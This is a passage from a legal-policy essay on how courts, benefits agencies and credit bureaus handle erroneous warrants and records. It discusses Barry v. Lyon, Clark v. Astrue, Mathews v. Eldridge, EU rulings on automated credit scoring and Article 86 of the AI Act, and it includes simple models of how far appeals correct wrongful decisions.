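The Court examined the basis of a UN listing but would not let a Dutch judge examine a Hungarian objection. One likely reason for the difference is that Hungary has courts, which must apply the same Charter, while the UN offered Kadi no court. The stakes were also much higher for Kadi, whose assets had been frozen for more than a decade. The UN committee had removed him from its list the year before he won.

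In the United States, Congress barred Social Security benefits for anyone who "is violating" a condition of probation or parole. The Social Security Administration relied on warrants from ordinary courts as findings of such violations. It collected the warrants, verified the identities and carefully matched them with its recipients. Investigators then asked the police to confirm the offence and the precautions against identity fraud, and to check that the warrant was still open.

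Recipients got a letter and had ten or thirty days to respond, depending on the benefit. They then had ninety days to show good cause, for example with a court document proving that the warrant was a mistake. Anyone who failed went without the benefit during any further appeal. Recipients were not allowed to accept that the warrant was valid and show instead that they had obeyed their probation officer.

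In *Clark v. Astrue* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that this practice violated the statute. When Congress makes a civil consequence depend on a fact, an agency must find the fact more likely than not, unless Congress has clearly set a lower standard. A court can issue a warrant on probable cause or reasonable suspicion, which are both lower standards. The judges distinguished a warrant issued by mistake from one properly issued against somebody who had done nothing wrong. For example, a probation officer might have given a woman permission to leave the state without anyone recording it. The court would have had grounds to suspect her, so the error would lie in treating that suspicion as the violation that the benefits statute requires.

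The agency objected that it wasn't equipped to investigate every case. The Second Circuit answered that Congress had required it to do so, and that the recipients were even less equipped. Many of the warrants were decades old and came from distant places that poor people could not afford to visit. The judges accepted that a warrant might create a presumption if the recipient learned the basis for it and could present evidence against it. They also said that Congress could authorise suspensions on mere suspicion if it did so clearly, but did not say whether that would be constitutional.

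The ruling had large effects, but they came slowly. According to the Social Security Administration's *Clark Court Order* (2024), the agency stopped these suspensions nationwide on 9 May 2011. A final order in April 2012 required it to repay withheld benefits to a class of people whose cases went back to October 2006. The Urban Justice Center's *Clark v. Astrue* (2019), a page from the organisation that brought the case, estimates that the benefits "may total $1 billion". Automated repayments began in late 2012, and staff started processing the many remaining cases by hand in 2013, so some people probably waited more than six years. Three of the five named plaintiffs turned out not to have violated anything, and another died with her case unresolved.

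### Walter Barry's warrant

The real case closest to Hallett's is *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. Federal law denies food assistance to people who are fleeing felony prosecution and whom the police are actively seeking. Michigan denied it to anyone with an outstanding felony warrant. A program called the "fugitive felon interface" compared the list of recipients with warrants in the state police database. When it found a match, it closed the person's case and generated a letter.

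The letter gave the reason as "a criminal justice disqualification" affecting the recipient or a member of their group, with an instruction to "contact your local law enforcement agency to resolve" it. Michigan had five kinds of criminal justice disqualification, and the letter didn't specify which one applied or mention a warrant, a charge or a court. Recipients could phone the benefits department, but the department had instructed its staff not to tell them that the computer had marked them as fugitives.

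Walter Barry, a man with a mental disability who lived with his mother Elaine in Detroit, received $186 a month in benefits. In December 2012 the benefits department wrote that the payments would stop on 1 February. Elaine asked for a hearing and took her son to the police, where an officer fingerprinted him and wrote a statement that he had no criminal history with the police department. On 31 January an administrative judge found that the benefits department couldn't establish any basis for the disqualification and ordered it to keep paying, and Barry didn't miss a payment.

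In May an investigator at the department found a warrant in Barry's name from September 1989 in the police database. His caseworker wrote that she "had to follow procedure and close the case again". Two more letters followed. Elaine asked for another hearing and pointed out that a judge had already decided the matter. By late July the hearing hadn't taken place and Barry hadn't received that month's benefits, and he sued. The next day the state attorney general's office told him that he would get the money, and finally gave his lawyer the details of the warrant.

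With those details, the police could work out that officers had arrested Barry's brother Darryl about twenty-five years earlier, and that Darryl had given Walter's name instead of his own. In August, the officer fingerprinted Walter again and wrote a second statement that Walter had no criminal history, then a third that he wasn't the man wanted in that case.

The department then entered an override in its computer and asked the hearing judge to dismiss the appeal because the department was no longer stopping the payments. The judge held the hearing anyway in September, noted that the override didn't comply with the department's policy, and ruled for Barry a second time. In October the county indicated by email that the case behind the warrant had ended in 1989 and that the warrant would come off the database. Eleven months later the department phoned Elaine to say that Barry had outstanding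 warrants. She took him to the police for the third time, the officer found his name still in the system, and Barry left with a fourth statement.

The police, not Michigan's program, caused the error in the match by putting Walter Barry's name on his brother's case. The program correctly found a warrant in Barry's name. If the county was right that the case had ended in 1989, the warrant was also an error in the finding.

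Donitha Copeland's case also involved a matching error. Somebody had stolen her identity, and there was a warrant for her arrest for writing bad cheques in Kalamazoo, a city she had never visited. The charge may have been sound against whoever wrote the cheques. To clear her name, Copeland had to find a lawyer who would work for free, travel to Kalamazoo, spend eight hours in jail and return for a hearing, where photographs showed that she wasn't the culprit.

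Kenneth Anderson's warrant seems to have been meant for him. The police had questioned him in 2009 about drugs in his home that belonged to his nephew, but they did not arrest him then or tell him about any warrant. The state's lawyers called the warrant erroneous, but nobody had established that it was. The clear error was one of fit, since Anderson needed oxygen around the clock and couldn't walk unaided, so he was not fleeing. Barry and Copeland weren't fleeing either, so their cases also contained errors of fit.

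The Sixth Circuit ruled for the plaintiffs on two separate grounds. Michigan's policy violated the federal statute, because a warrant alone doesn't show that a person is fleeing or that the police are actively seeking them. The letter violated the constitutional right to due process, because recipients couldn't tell what they had to dispute or how to get their benefits back. If the letter had named the warrant, the charge and the court, Anderson would have known why he was losing his food assistance, but the policy would still have been unlawful and he would still have been entitled to the assistance. The judges also noted that a genuine fugitive might have no claim to benefits but could still complain about the letter.

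Michigan argued that the real cause of the harm was the faulty police records and the plaintiffs' failure to get them corrected. The courts replied that the records had not harmed the plaintiffs until the benefits department used them. Under this reasoning, a body that relies on a finding is responsible for that choice, even when someone else made the mistake.

The ruling limited the effect of the warrants but did not correct any of them. After the trial court's order, an old warrant could no longer stop Barry's food assistance by itself. It could still cause him trouble if the police stopped him in the street, and the attorney general's office had told him he could get a password to use if that happened. A federal rule in effect since November 2015 also tightened the definition of fleeing. A state must now show, among other things, that the person knew about the warrant or should have expected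 it, and took some action to avoid arrest. A state can instead choose to disqualify people only when a police officer presents a felony warrant for escape or flight.

### How much procedure is due

The judges in Barry's case checked the letter against a short list of things a notice must contain. American courts usually apply the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* to larger questions, such as whether a hearing must be held before the payment stops.

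George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports and wrote to him that his disability had ended. The agency gave its reasons and let him reply in writing, and his benefits then stopped. He could have a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that the hearing had to come before his benefits were stopped, as the Supreme Court had required for welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

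The Court weighed Eldridge's interest and the risk of error against the burden on the government. Roughly, if a safeguard lowers the probability of a mistake by Δp, a mistake causes the person a loss of L, and the safeguard costs the government C per case, the test favours the safeguard when Δp × L > C. The judges didn't use a formula, and they gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgments.

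Eldridge lost. The Court thought his interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits didn't depend on financial need. Brennan replied in dissent that the bank had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and that the family was sleeping in one bed. The majority also considered the risk of error fairly low, since such decisions usually rested on standard reports by specialists who had examined the patient. Eldridge's agency was therefore also relying on other people's conclusions, but those specialists had at least investigated the question the agency had to answer, whereas Hallett's judge had not investigated whether Hallett was fleeing.

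The parties in *Eldridge* disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Among people who appealed to a hearing after the agency had reconsidered their cases, 58.6 per cent won. These winners made up only 3.3 per cent of everyone whose benefits the agency had stopped or refused. The Court warned that bare statistics rarely measure the fairness of a procedure well. Using the lower figure as the error rate means assuming that the agency was right about everyone who didn't appeal, which nobody had established.

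The value of a hearing under this test also depends on what the law allows people to argue there. In Doe's case, Δp was zero for a hearing about danger, because no evidence about danger could have changed the outcome. In Barry's case, telling him which warrant the computer had found would have cost almost nothing and might have uncovered his brother's alias months earlier. The test is therefore most useful for errors that the forum can correct. Where a statute makes a false finding conclusive, a court applying the test could decide that no further procedure is worth its cost.

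### Scores, explanations and the AI Act

Under European data protection law, the question is instead which institution really made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Because it is a private company, its scores are not official findings, but they pass from one institution to another in much the same way. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation, but it withheld the weights as a trade secret and said that the lender had made the decision.

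The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lack protection, because the credit agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score. The ruling makes the body that produced the input accountable too. It wouldn't cover Hallett's warrant, since a judge signed it. The agency's nightly check is fully automated, but the regulation allows such decisions where a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards.

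A companion ruling on the same day did concern an official finding. When a German court released people from their remaining debts after insolvency, the public register showed this for six months, while SCHUFA kept its own copy for three years. The Court of Justice held that a credit agency may not keep such information longer than the public register does. For Hallett, an equivalent rule would require the benefits agency to delete its copy of a warrant once the court's record was gone.

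In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer can see. Such an explanation would help someone notice a wrong debt in their file but wouldn't remove it.

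Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the organisation that used an AI system in making it. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including many that assess people for public benefits or credit. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

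The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The proposal kept the date for Article 86 but postponed the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. If it were adopted in that form, people would have a right to an explanation about a category of systems that was not yet in force. Hallett would probably have no claim in any case, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out fixed rules written by people, such as a program that stops a payment when there is a warrant.

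### Who wins in court

Stewart's survey of 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions suggests that explanations like these may not be enough. Among challengers who had evidence about the system, 94 per cent won, both with and without a detailed explanation. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. In six cases against online platforms, the challengers could examine the algorithms closely but still lost, which Stewart attributes to a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

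The exact percentages deserve little weight. One person coded every case, and 48 of the 168 were still unresolved. Stewart counts 120 resolved cases in one table and 121 in another. The paper also discusses three lost cases as examples where evidence was not enough, but its database lists all three as having had no evidence. Reclassifying them would widen the gap between the two groups, so the main pattern probably holds.

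Many of the 168 disputes never reached a judgment. Stewart counts settlements of at least $50,000, regulators' findings and some audits as successes, but none of these necessarily means that anyone corrected a personal record. The searches used terms such as "machine learning" and "risk assessment", which can miss simple comparisons of two lists. The database omits *Barry v. Lyon*, a federal appeals court's ruling against an automated benefits system. Barry's best evidence was his fingerprints and the number of a 1989 police case, which is a different kind of evidence from what Stewart recommends. Testing Michigan's program with altered inputs would have shown what everybody already knew, that it stopped payments to people with warrants.

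### Lawful decisions that may be wrong

A court may uphold an unwise or unfair rule because the legal standard can be very low. To uphold the gun law, the Supreme Court needed only to conclude that Congress could "rationally" have treated an allegedly invalid conviction as a sign of danger. Judges can also misjudge what the law requires, as Dutch administrative judges concluded they had in earlier rulings on childcare benefits. Brennan's dissent did not change the outcome for Lewis, but philosophers can use his argument about reliability regardless of how many justices agreed with it.

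Court rulings are weaker evidence about whether safeguards work. Nobody in Clark's case counted how many violation warrants were wrong. The agency didn't argue that most of them were probably right, and the plaintiffs relied on several lawyers' statements about how easily courts issue them. These plaintiffs could win on the meaning of a statute without anyone measuring the error rate, as could the people who have sued over citizenship checks on American voters.

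Barry's record shows the same problem for one person. In November 2014, Michigan's lawyer told the trial court that all his warrants had been resolved. Almost two years later, the Sixth Circuit found nothing in the case file to confirm or refute this.

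## Tests of what records and corrections can do

Better record-keeping would show whether anyone had cleared Walter Barry's warrants. It is less clear whether better records would also reveal that a warrant was wrong, or stop a corrected one from reappearing. Most of the evidence comes from outside welfare offices, in studies of decision records for datasets and social media posts and of American credit reports.

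### What a record has to answer

Organisations usually keep the evidence behind a decision and the result. They less often record who applied which rule to which material, and how far the result was meant to apply. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, asks what such a record must contain. Someone with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the result, see its limits, work through the decision again and challenge it. The record must also be a true account of the decision.

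Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by imagining a record that leaves one of them unanswered and asking what its reader could no longer do. If a warrant record doesn't state its limits, for instance, a benefits agency can easily read "active warrant" as "fugitive". A line saying that the warrant doesn't establish flight would at least alert whoever writes the agency's software to the error of fit.

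Brandes also distinguishes four properties that people tend to confuse. A record has *conformance* if it passes mechanical checks, such as having every required field filled in. It has *adequacy* if its answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. It has *fidelity* if it accurately describes how the decision was made, which can only be established with evidence from outside the record. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it has adequacy and fidelity, so a sufficient record can describe a bad decision.

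Brandes tested what mechanical checks can catch by writing three fictional records, about a disputed label in a dataset, permission to publish an image and a change in a clinical-trial registry, and making 164 copies of them, each with a single defect. The basic check, which tests only whether a record has the right structure, rejected all 51 copies with a missing section and none of the other 113, whose defects included blank answers and rules that cited unlisted evidence. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes had designed the checks and the defects together, so the checks were almost certain to catch them. The results therefore don't show how often such checks would catch mistakes in real records.

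Brandes's counterexamples are more informative, because a single one proves that a check can fail. In the dataset record, the annotators had split two to one. Brandes rewrote the dissent as agreement and called the decision unanimous, and the false record passed every check. A program that reads only the record can compare its parts with each other or with a template, so it can't detect a consistent falsehood. Someone would have to check the annotation platform's own log of the votes, which the record's author didn't write. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, which includes one account of people changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

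Another of the constructed records was honest and complete, but the decision in it was wrong. The rule covered changes made after a trial had begun enrolling patients, and the system had applied it to an earlier change. None of the general checks detected the error, but a reader could find it because the record included both the rule and the dates. The record also explained where to send an objection. The mistake would have been just as serious with a less detailed record, but much harder to find.

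Brandes tried the ten questions on real records too. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that remove a post or suspend an account must give reasons, and they file a version of those reasons in a public database. Brandes graded the database's form, and 25 statements from 25 platforms:

| Question | Does the form have room for an answer? | Statements with a full answer, out of 25 |
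|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Partly | 7 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | 0 |
| What material did the decider use? | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | Yes | 25 |
| What does the status not establish? | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No | 1 |
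| Can anyone repeat the decision? | No | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

Eighteen of the statements had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted partway through the coding. One platform typed "VIDE", French for "empty", into the compulsory field for the facts. The missing appeal route may matter less than it seems, because the Act requires platforms to state it in the notice they send to the user, and Brandes did not examine those notices.

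These results are tentative. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. All but two of the graded statements came from a single day, and the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements. Brandes didn't test whether people who receive a sufficient record understand or challenge decisions any better.

### Recording the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want records of the whole process, from the decision to commission a system to the audits of its results. They call this *reviewability*. Hallett's agency would have to keep records of why it uses warrants at all, its contract with the software company, its tests of the name matching, each night's matches, and what happened to the people whose payments stopped. The records should show what staff and computers actually did, because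 practice often departs from the manual. Cobbe and colleagues don't want organisations to record everything, because irrelevant files can overwhelm reviewers and the files threaten people's privacy.

Their wider view is especially useful for errors of fit. A record of Hallett's case may not show why the agency treats a warrant as proof of flight, because somebody decided that when ordering the software. A memo from that time might show that nobody had considered the difference between having a warrant and fleeing.

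Cobbe and colleagues based their approach on English administrative law, in which judges generally ask whether a decision-maker followed a proper process rather than whether the result was right. But the law also forbids decision-makers to rely on inaccurate facts, so a review of the process can sometimes detect a false warrant, though the reviewer would need evidence from the court. Cobbe and colleagues admit that even a reviewable system may not capture its interactions with other systems.

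### A signed and fully logged mistake

A *verifiable credential* is a digital statement that its issuer signs with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has adopted a standard format for such credentials, as Biometric Update reported in *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. A late draft of that standard, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". After confirming that a credential is authentic and current, the recipient still has to decide whether to believe its claims.

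Suppose Hallett's county adopts all of these ideas. Hallett is sitting in the courtroom, but the clerk marks him absent. The judge reads the clerk's note and issues a warrant. The court's computer signs the warrant and logs the judge, the time and the note. That night the agency's computer confirms that the signature is valid and that the court hasn't withdrawn the warrant, matches it to the right Tom Hallett, logs the rule it is applying and stops his payment. His letter names the warrant, the court and the rule. The log accurately records what everyone did, and an auditor can trace the stopped payment back to the clerk's note without finding a gap. But the note is wrong, and the signature proves only that the mistake came from the court.

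Checking more signatures wouldn't help. In the earlier register, 880 of the 1,000 warrants were sound. If all 1,000 are genuine court documents, they all pass, and 88 per cent of those that pass are still sound. Suppose the court usher keeps a separate attendance sheet, which contradicts 90 of the 120 unsound warrants and, because of the usher's own mistakes, 44 of the sound ones. Of the 866 warrants it doesn't contradict, 836 are sound, or 96.5 per cent. The 134 it does contradict are worth a phone call. The usher's sheet may be less tidy than the signed record, but it is useful because the usher could see whether Hallett was there.

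Hallett can see from the log exactly which note to dispute. If the clerk read from the wrong day's list, the court could also look up everyone else marked absent that morning, and the agency could work out whose payments it had stopped as a result. Someone has to discover the first mistake before any of this can happen.

### Checking a copy against its source

The three national American credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold files on roughly 200 million people. About 30,000 lenders, debt collectors, public offices and other suppliers send them information. Most of it is private companies' claims about debts, but other institutions rely on these claims much as they rely on official findings. Federal law has given people the right to dispute this information since 1970, so there is unusually good evidence about what happens when they do.

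A person can complain to the supplier directly or through the bureau, as the Third Circuit explained in *Ingram v. Waypoint*. A supplier that hears of a dispute from a bureau must investigate it, according to Hallam (2023), in *Third Circuit Holds That Furnisher Who Receives Notice of an Indirect Dispute*. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, criticises the usual route, through the bureau, in *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026). It says the bureau uploads the complaint, reduces it to a two- or three-digit code, sends it to the supplier and accepts whatever the supplier answers, even if the person has a court judgment in their favour. Around 2013, however, the bureaus changed their shared system so that it also forwards supporting documents.

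The bureau's entry is a copy of the supplier's, so comparing the two can catch copying errors but not the supplier's own errors, which will appear in both records.

In 1993 somebody used the details of Jennifer Cushman, a college student, to get three credit cards, and ran up debts of about $2,400. The thief may have been a member of her household. Cushman told the credit bureau Trans Union that the debts weren't hers. A clerk phoned two of the card companies and asked whether their details for her matched the bureau's. They did, because the thief had given Cushman's real name, address and social security number, so the debts stayed on her report. The bureau paid its clerks $7.50 an hour and expected them to complete ten investigations an hour. When Cushman later complained to the card companies, an employee at one compared her handwriting with the application and recognised the fraud. The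 other two reached a similar conclusion.

In *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* (1997), the Third Circuit held that a credit bureau's reinvestigation "must consist of something more than merely parroting information received from other sources". How much more depends on whether the bureau has reason to think the source is unreliable, and on how the cost of checking compares with the harm a mistake could do. The court held only that a jury could reasonably find that Trans Union had broken the law.

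They relied on *Henson*, a Seventh Circuit case in which the false entry was in a state court's docket. A credit bureau may initially trust court records, because checking all of them would be wasteful. Once someone disputes an entry, the bureau has only that entry to check, and trusting the docket alone may no longer be reasonable. Under a similar rule, Hallett's agency could start from the warrant but might have to phone the court when he complained, much as Dutch agencies must report reasonable doubts to the municipality. But the American rule comes from a statute on credit bureaus and doesn't bind benefits agencies.

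According to Sarvadi (2026), courts in later cases ask whether a reasonable reinvestigation could have uncovered the error. Bureaus have kept arguing for narrower readings of their duty to reinvestigate. In *Norman v. Trans Union* (2020), the bureau had refused to reinvestigate an inquiry on a man's file because the file accurately showed that somebody had made the inquiry. The judge called this view "artificially narrow". The National Consumer Law Center complains that other courts excuse bureaus whenever a dispute looks "legal" rather than factual, including in a Florida case where the identity thief had pleaded guilty.

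### How many credit reports are wrong?

The Federal Trade Commission paid for a study in which 1,001 randomly selected people checked their reports from all three credit bureaus with a researcher's help and disputed any apparent mistake that could affect their credit scores. According to its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), 262 people (26 per cent) found something to dispute, and the bureaus changed something for 206 of them (21 per cent of the whole group). Scores changed for 129 people, and 52 people (5 per cent) moved into a better risk category that might have got them a cheaper car loan. The Utah Legislature's *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports* gives 2.2 per cent for serious errors in the same study, because it counts reports rather than people, and each person has three.

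The Commission treated an error as confirmed whenever a bureau changed the disputed item. Advocates often cite the result as showing that one person in five has a "verified" error, but bureaus also delete items because a supplier can't be reached, as Trans Union did with one of Cushman's three debts. The study also didn't count false debts that a bureau wrongly left in place. A year later the researchers interviewed 121 people who had lost at least part of a dispute, and 84 still thought something on their reports was wrong, though some were probably mistaken. Because the study used the dispute process to decide which items were wrong, it can't show how accurate that process is.

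Newer figures show how much the results depend on the bureaus' behaviour. ProPublica (2026), a non-profit newsroom, analysed complaints sent through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent of them in the customer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 per cent in 2025, as the Trump administration cut back the regulator's work. TransUnion's rate roughly halved. Equifax, which had just agreed to a binding settlement with the regulator, had no similar fall. The bureaus reply that many complaints are illegitimate. A rise in illegitimate complaints would lower the rate, but it is hard to see why it would affect Equifax so much less.

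The number of complaints isn't a good measure of errors either. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 6.6 million for 2025. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts credit and consumer reporting at 88 per cent of the total. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports that the CFPB attributes part of the growth in complaints to AI tools and to firms that dispute accurate entries to raise their clients' credit scores.

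Some of the complaints are clearly sound. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. She sent the bureaus documents showing that the debt was his, and all three replied that they had verified it was hers. She later sent TransUnion a letter from the loan's own account manager and got back a postcard saying the bureau didn't believe the dispute came from her. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 people responding to disputes over 38 million items. If each worked 2,000 hours and did everything by hand, each would have had to settle about 110 items an hour, eleven times the pace of Cushman's clerk.

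### Making a correction last

Suppliers send the bureaus fresh data, usually every month. If a lender hasn't corrected its own files after a consumer wins a dispute, its next delivery puts the deleted debt back.

Terry Cousin's brother repeatedly borrowed money in Cousin's name. To keep the false debts off Cousin's report, Trans Union used a computer flag that blocked an entry even if the lender sent it again. The flag expired once the lender had left the entry out for twelve months in a row. Trans Union flagged a false mobile phone account in March 1995, but the account was back on the report by November 1996, when Cousin tried to buy a car. A finance company had also re-sent an old car loan that Trans Union had deleted three years earlier, this time with a different prefix on the account number. The finance company turned Cousin down because of its own internal record of that loan and Equifax's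 separate record of the phone account, so even a perfect correction at Trans Union wouldn't have got him the car.

In *Cousin v. Trans Union Corporation* (2001), the Fifth Circuit thought a jury could find the twelve-month limit unreasonable, since a permanent flag would have been easy. It still threw out an award of more than $4.5 million for lack of evidence that Trans Union had acted wilfully or that Cousin had suffered actual damage.

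Congress had by then tightened the rules. A bureau may now restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that the item is complete and accurate, and it must notify the person within five business days of doing so. Suppliers must correct, delete or permanently block information that turns out to be wrong. These rules may well have worked, because when Federal Trade Commission researchers checked again after a year, a deleted item had returned for only 2 of 202 people. However, a sample that small is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. Neither of the two people affected remembered getting a notice.

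For a correction to Hallett's warrant to last, several people have to do their part:

1. The court must correct its own record, because every later delivery of data starts there. An override at the benefits department alone didn't stop Barry's warrant from returning.
2. The correction needs an identifier that stays the same when somebody renumbers the case.
3. The court or the police must know who received the warrant and send the correction to all of them.
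4. Each recipient must change its copy and block the old entry for as long as anyone might send it again, without blocking a new warrant that Hallett really has earned.
5. Each recipient must also reopen the decisions it based on the warrant.
6. Someone should check some weeks later that the entry hasn't come back.

Small failure rates add up. If six bodies hold copies of a false warrant and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of acting on a correction, the chance that all six do so is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. Roughly one in four people who win the dispute would still have the false warrant on file somewhere.

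Bodies that use the warrant could avoid much of this by keeping no copies and checking the court's computer each time they need it. Verifiable credentials help because a recipient can check whether the issuer has withdrawn one. But a live check spreads a new mistake as quickly as a correction, and it doesn't undo past decisions. Once the court withdraws the warrant, the agency's computer will pay Hallett next month, but an official may still have to arrange payment for the months he missed.

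## Models and statistics of how much error appeals remove

Hallett gets his money back only if he appeals and wins, and many people in his position do neither. A short formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a system flags *N* people, a share *w* of them wrongly. A share *a* of the wrongly flagged people contest the decision, and a share *s* of those succeed. The number of wrongful outcomes left is

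*N* × *w* × (1 − *a* × *s*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *N* be 10,000, *w* 0.2, *a* 0.4 and *s* 0.8. The agency wrongly stops 2,000 people's payments. Of these people, 800 appeal and 640 win, which leaves 1,360 mistakes in place. The tribunal gets four out of five of the appealed cases right, but appeals correct only 32 per cent of the agency's mistakes.

Now suppose that half of the 2,000 mistakes lie in a finding that the tribunal may not reopen, such as a warrant. Appeals can correct only the other 1,000, so they remove 320 mistakes and leave 1,680. Even if everybody appealed and the tribunal never erred on the questions it could examine, 1,000 mistakes would remain.

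The agency could instead phone the courts before stopping any payments. If that removed half the wrongful flags, and the tribunal could reopen everything, appeals would correct 320 of the remaining 1,000 mistakes and leave 680. Appeals alone would leave 680 only if 82.5 per cent of wrongly flagged people appealed, about twice as many as before, and their success rate did not fall.

The formula leaves out the time an appeal takes, so someone who wins after eight months counts the same as someone who never lost a payment. Suppose an appeal takes eight months, and the agency reassesses everyone after a year, so that an uncorrected mistake lasts twelve months. Without appeals, the 2,000 people would go without their payments for 24,000 months in total. The 640 winners each get their payments back four months early, which removes 2,560 of those months, or about 11 per cent. Back pay will eventually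 cover the missing money, but it won't reverse an eviction. If the agency kept paying people until their appeals were over, the winners would lose nothing, but the agency would also pay some people who weren't entitled to the money.

### Who has a reason to appeal

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, made an economic argument that appeals can be a better use of money than improving the first decision. The losing side often knows whether a decision was wrong, and an appeals process uses that knowledge at low cost because the higher tribunal hears only the cases that losers bring to it. For example, hearing the appeals of those who complain costs less than phoning the courts about 10,000 people. Shavell thought his argument also explained why the losers, rather than the higher tribunal, choose which cases to reopen.

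A footnote in Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) explains how the cost of an appeal can separate wrong decisions from right ones. Let *R*c be what a person can expect to gain from an appeal if the decision was wrong, *R*n what they can expect to gain if it was right, and *c* what the appeal costs them. If *R*c > *c* > *R*n, people appeal if and only if the decision was wrong. The state can charge a fee if appeals are so cheap that everyone would bring one, or pay a subsidy if they are so expensive that nobody would.

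Suppose Hallett's benefit is worth $4,000, and the tribunal allows 80 per cent of sound appeals and 10 per cent of unsound ones. An appeal is worth $3,200 to Hallett and $400 to a real fugitive. If appealing costs $1,000 in time and travel, Hallett will appeal and the fugitive won't. If it costs $100, both will, but a $500 fee would deter the fugitive. If it costs $3,500, neither will, but a free lawyer worth $1,000 would lead Hallett to appeal. When the cost deters fugitives but not people flagged by mistake, every wrongly flagged person appeals, and 400 of the 2,000 mistakes remain.

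The scheme works only if people can see a gap between *R*c and *R*n. Suppose the agency's letters mention only an "eligibility review", and none of the 10,000 people can tell whether the agency made a mistake. Each knows only that 20 per cent of the decisions are wrong, so each values an appeal at 0.2 × $3,200 + 0.8 × $400, or $960. If appealing costs $1,000, nobody appeals, and if it costs $900, everybody does. No fee or subsidy can get only the wronged people to appeal, because everyone values an appeal equally. Hallett knows that he hasn't moved house in six years, but he can't tell from the letter that this matters.

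The gap also disappears if the tribunal consults only the police register. The warrant appears there whether the person is Hallett or a fugitive, so both have the same chance of winning. If that chance is 10 per cent, an appeal is worth $400 to each. Hallett may be certain that the agency has wronged him and still sensibly decide not to spend $1,000 on an appeal. The agency might then take the low number of appeals as a sign that its decisions are good. These two failures correspond to the conditions on detection and reopening in the intermediate view of legitimacy.

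Shavell's article dealt with litigants who are unsure about errors or who differ from one another. Fees are especially problematic when litigants differ in wealth. In April to June 2026, 17 per cent of the cases that the UK's main immigration tribunal closed ended because the appellant hadn't paid the fee, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The statistics don't distinguish appellants with strong cases who couldn't afford the fee from those with weak cases, who would be the only ones not to pay on Shavell's simplest assumptions.

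Shavell's *Reply* answers Edward Schwartz, who had objected to the assumption that appeal judges infer nothing from a person's decision to appeal. If only wronged people appeal, a judge could reason that every appeal must be sound and allow them all, which would soon attract unsound ones. Shavell did not think this objection damaged the model. The civil procedure teachers he asked agreed that it would be unseemly for a judge to justify a judgment by citing the fact that someone had appealed.

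Appeals may also prevent mistakes from being made. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of an appeal leads decision-makers to decide better in the first place, at little cost when they can foresee which decisions people would challenge. The share of wrongful flags, *w*, would then fall as appeals become more effective, so a formula with a fixed *w* understates their value. With a borrowed finding, however, much of this pressure falls on the institution that used the finding rather than the one that made it. If Hallett wins, the tribunal reverses the benefits agency's decision, but the court clerk who marked him absent may never hear about it. The agency's managers might check warrants more carefully, but only if losing appeals has consequences for them.

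### Enough to get a review, enough to win

In Huang and Grote's terms, the evidence a person needs to trigger a review strongly affects *a*, and the evidence needed to overturn the decision affects *s*. Huang and Grote require evidence of a serious possibility of error for a review, and they let each legal system or practice decide what counts as compelling.

How many mistakes an easier trigger removes depends on who has to gather the rest of the evidence. Suppose Hallett's agency starts to accept any receipt or letter as grounds for a review, and *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the additional people have to obtain their own court orders and only 40 per cent succeed, 1,200 of the 2,000 mistakes remain. If the reviewer phones the court for them and they succeed as often as everyone else, 1,040 remain.

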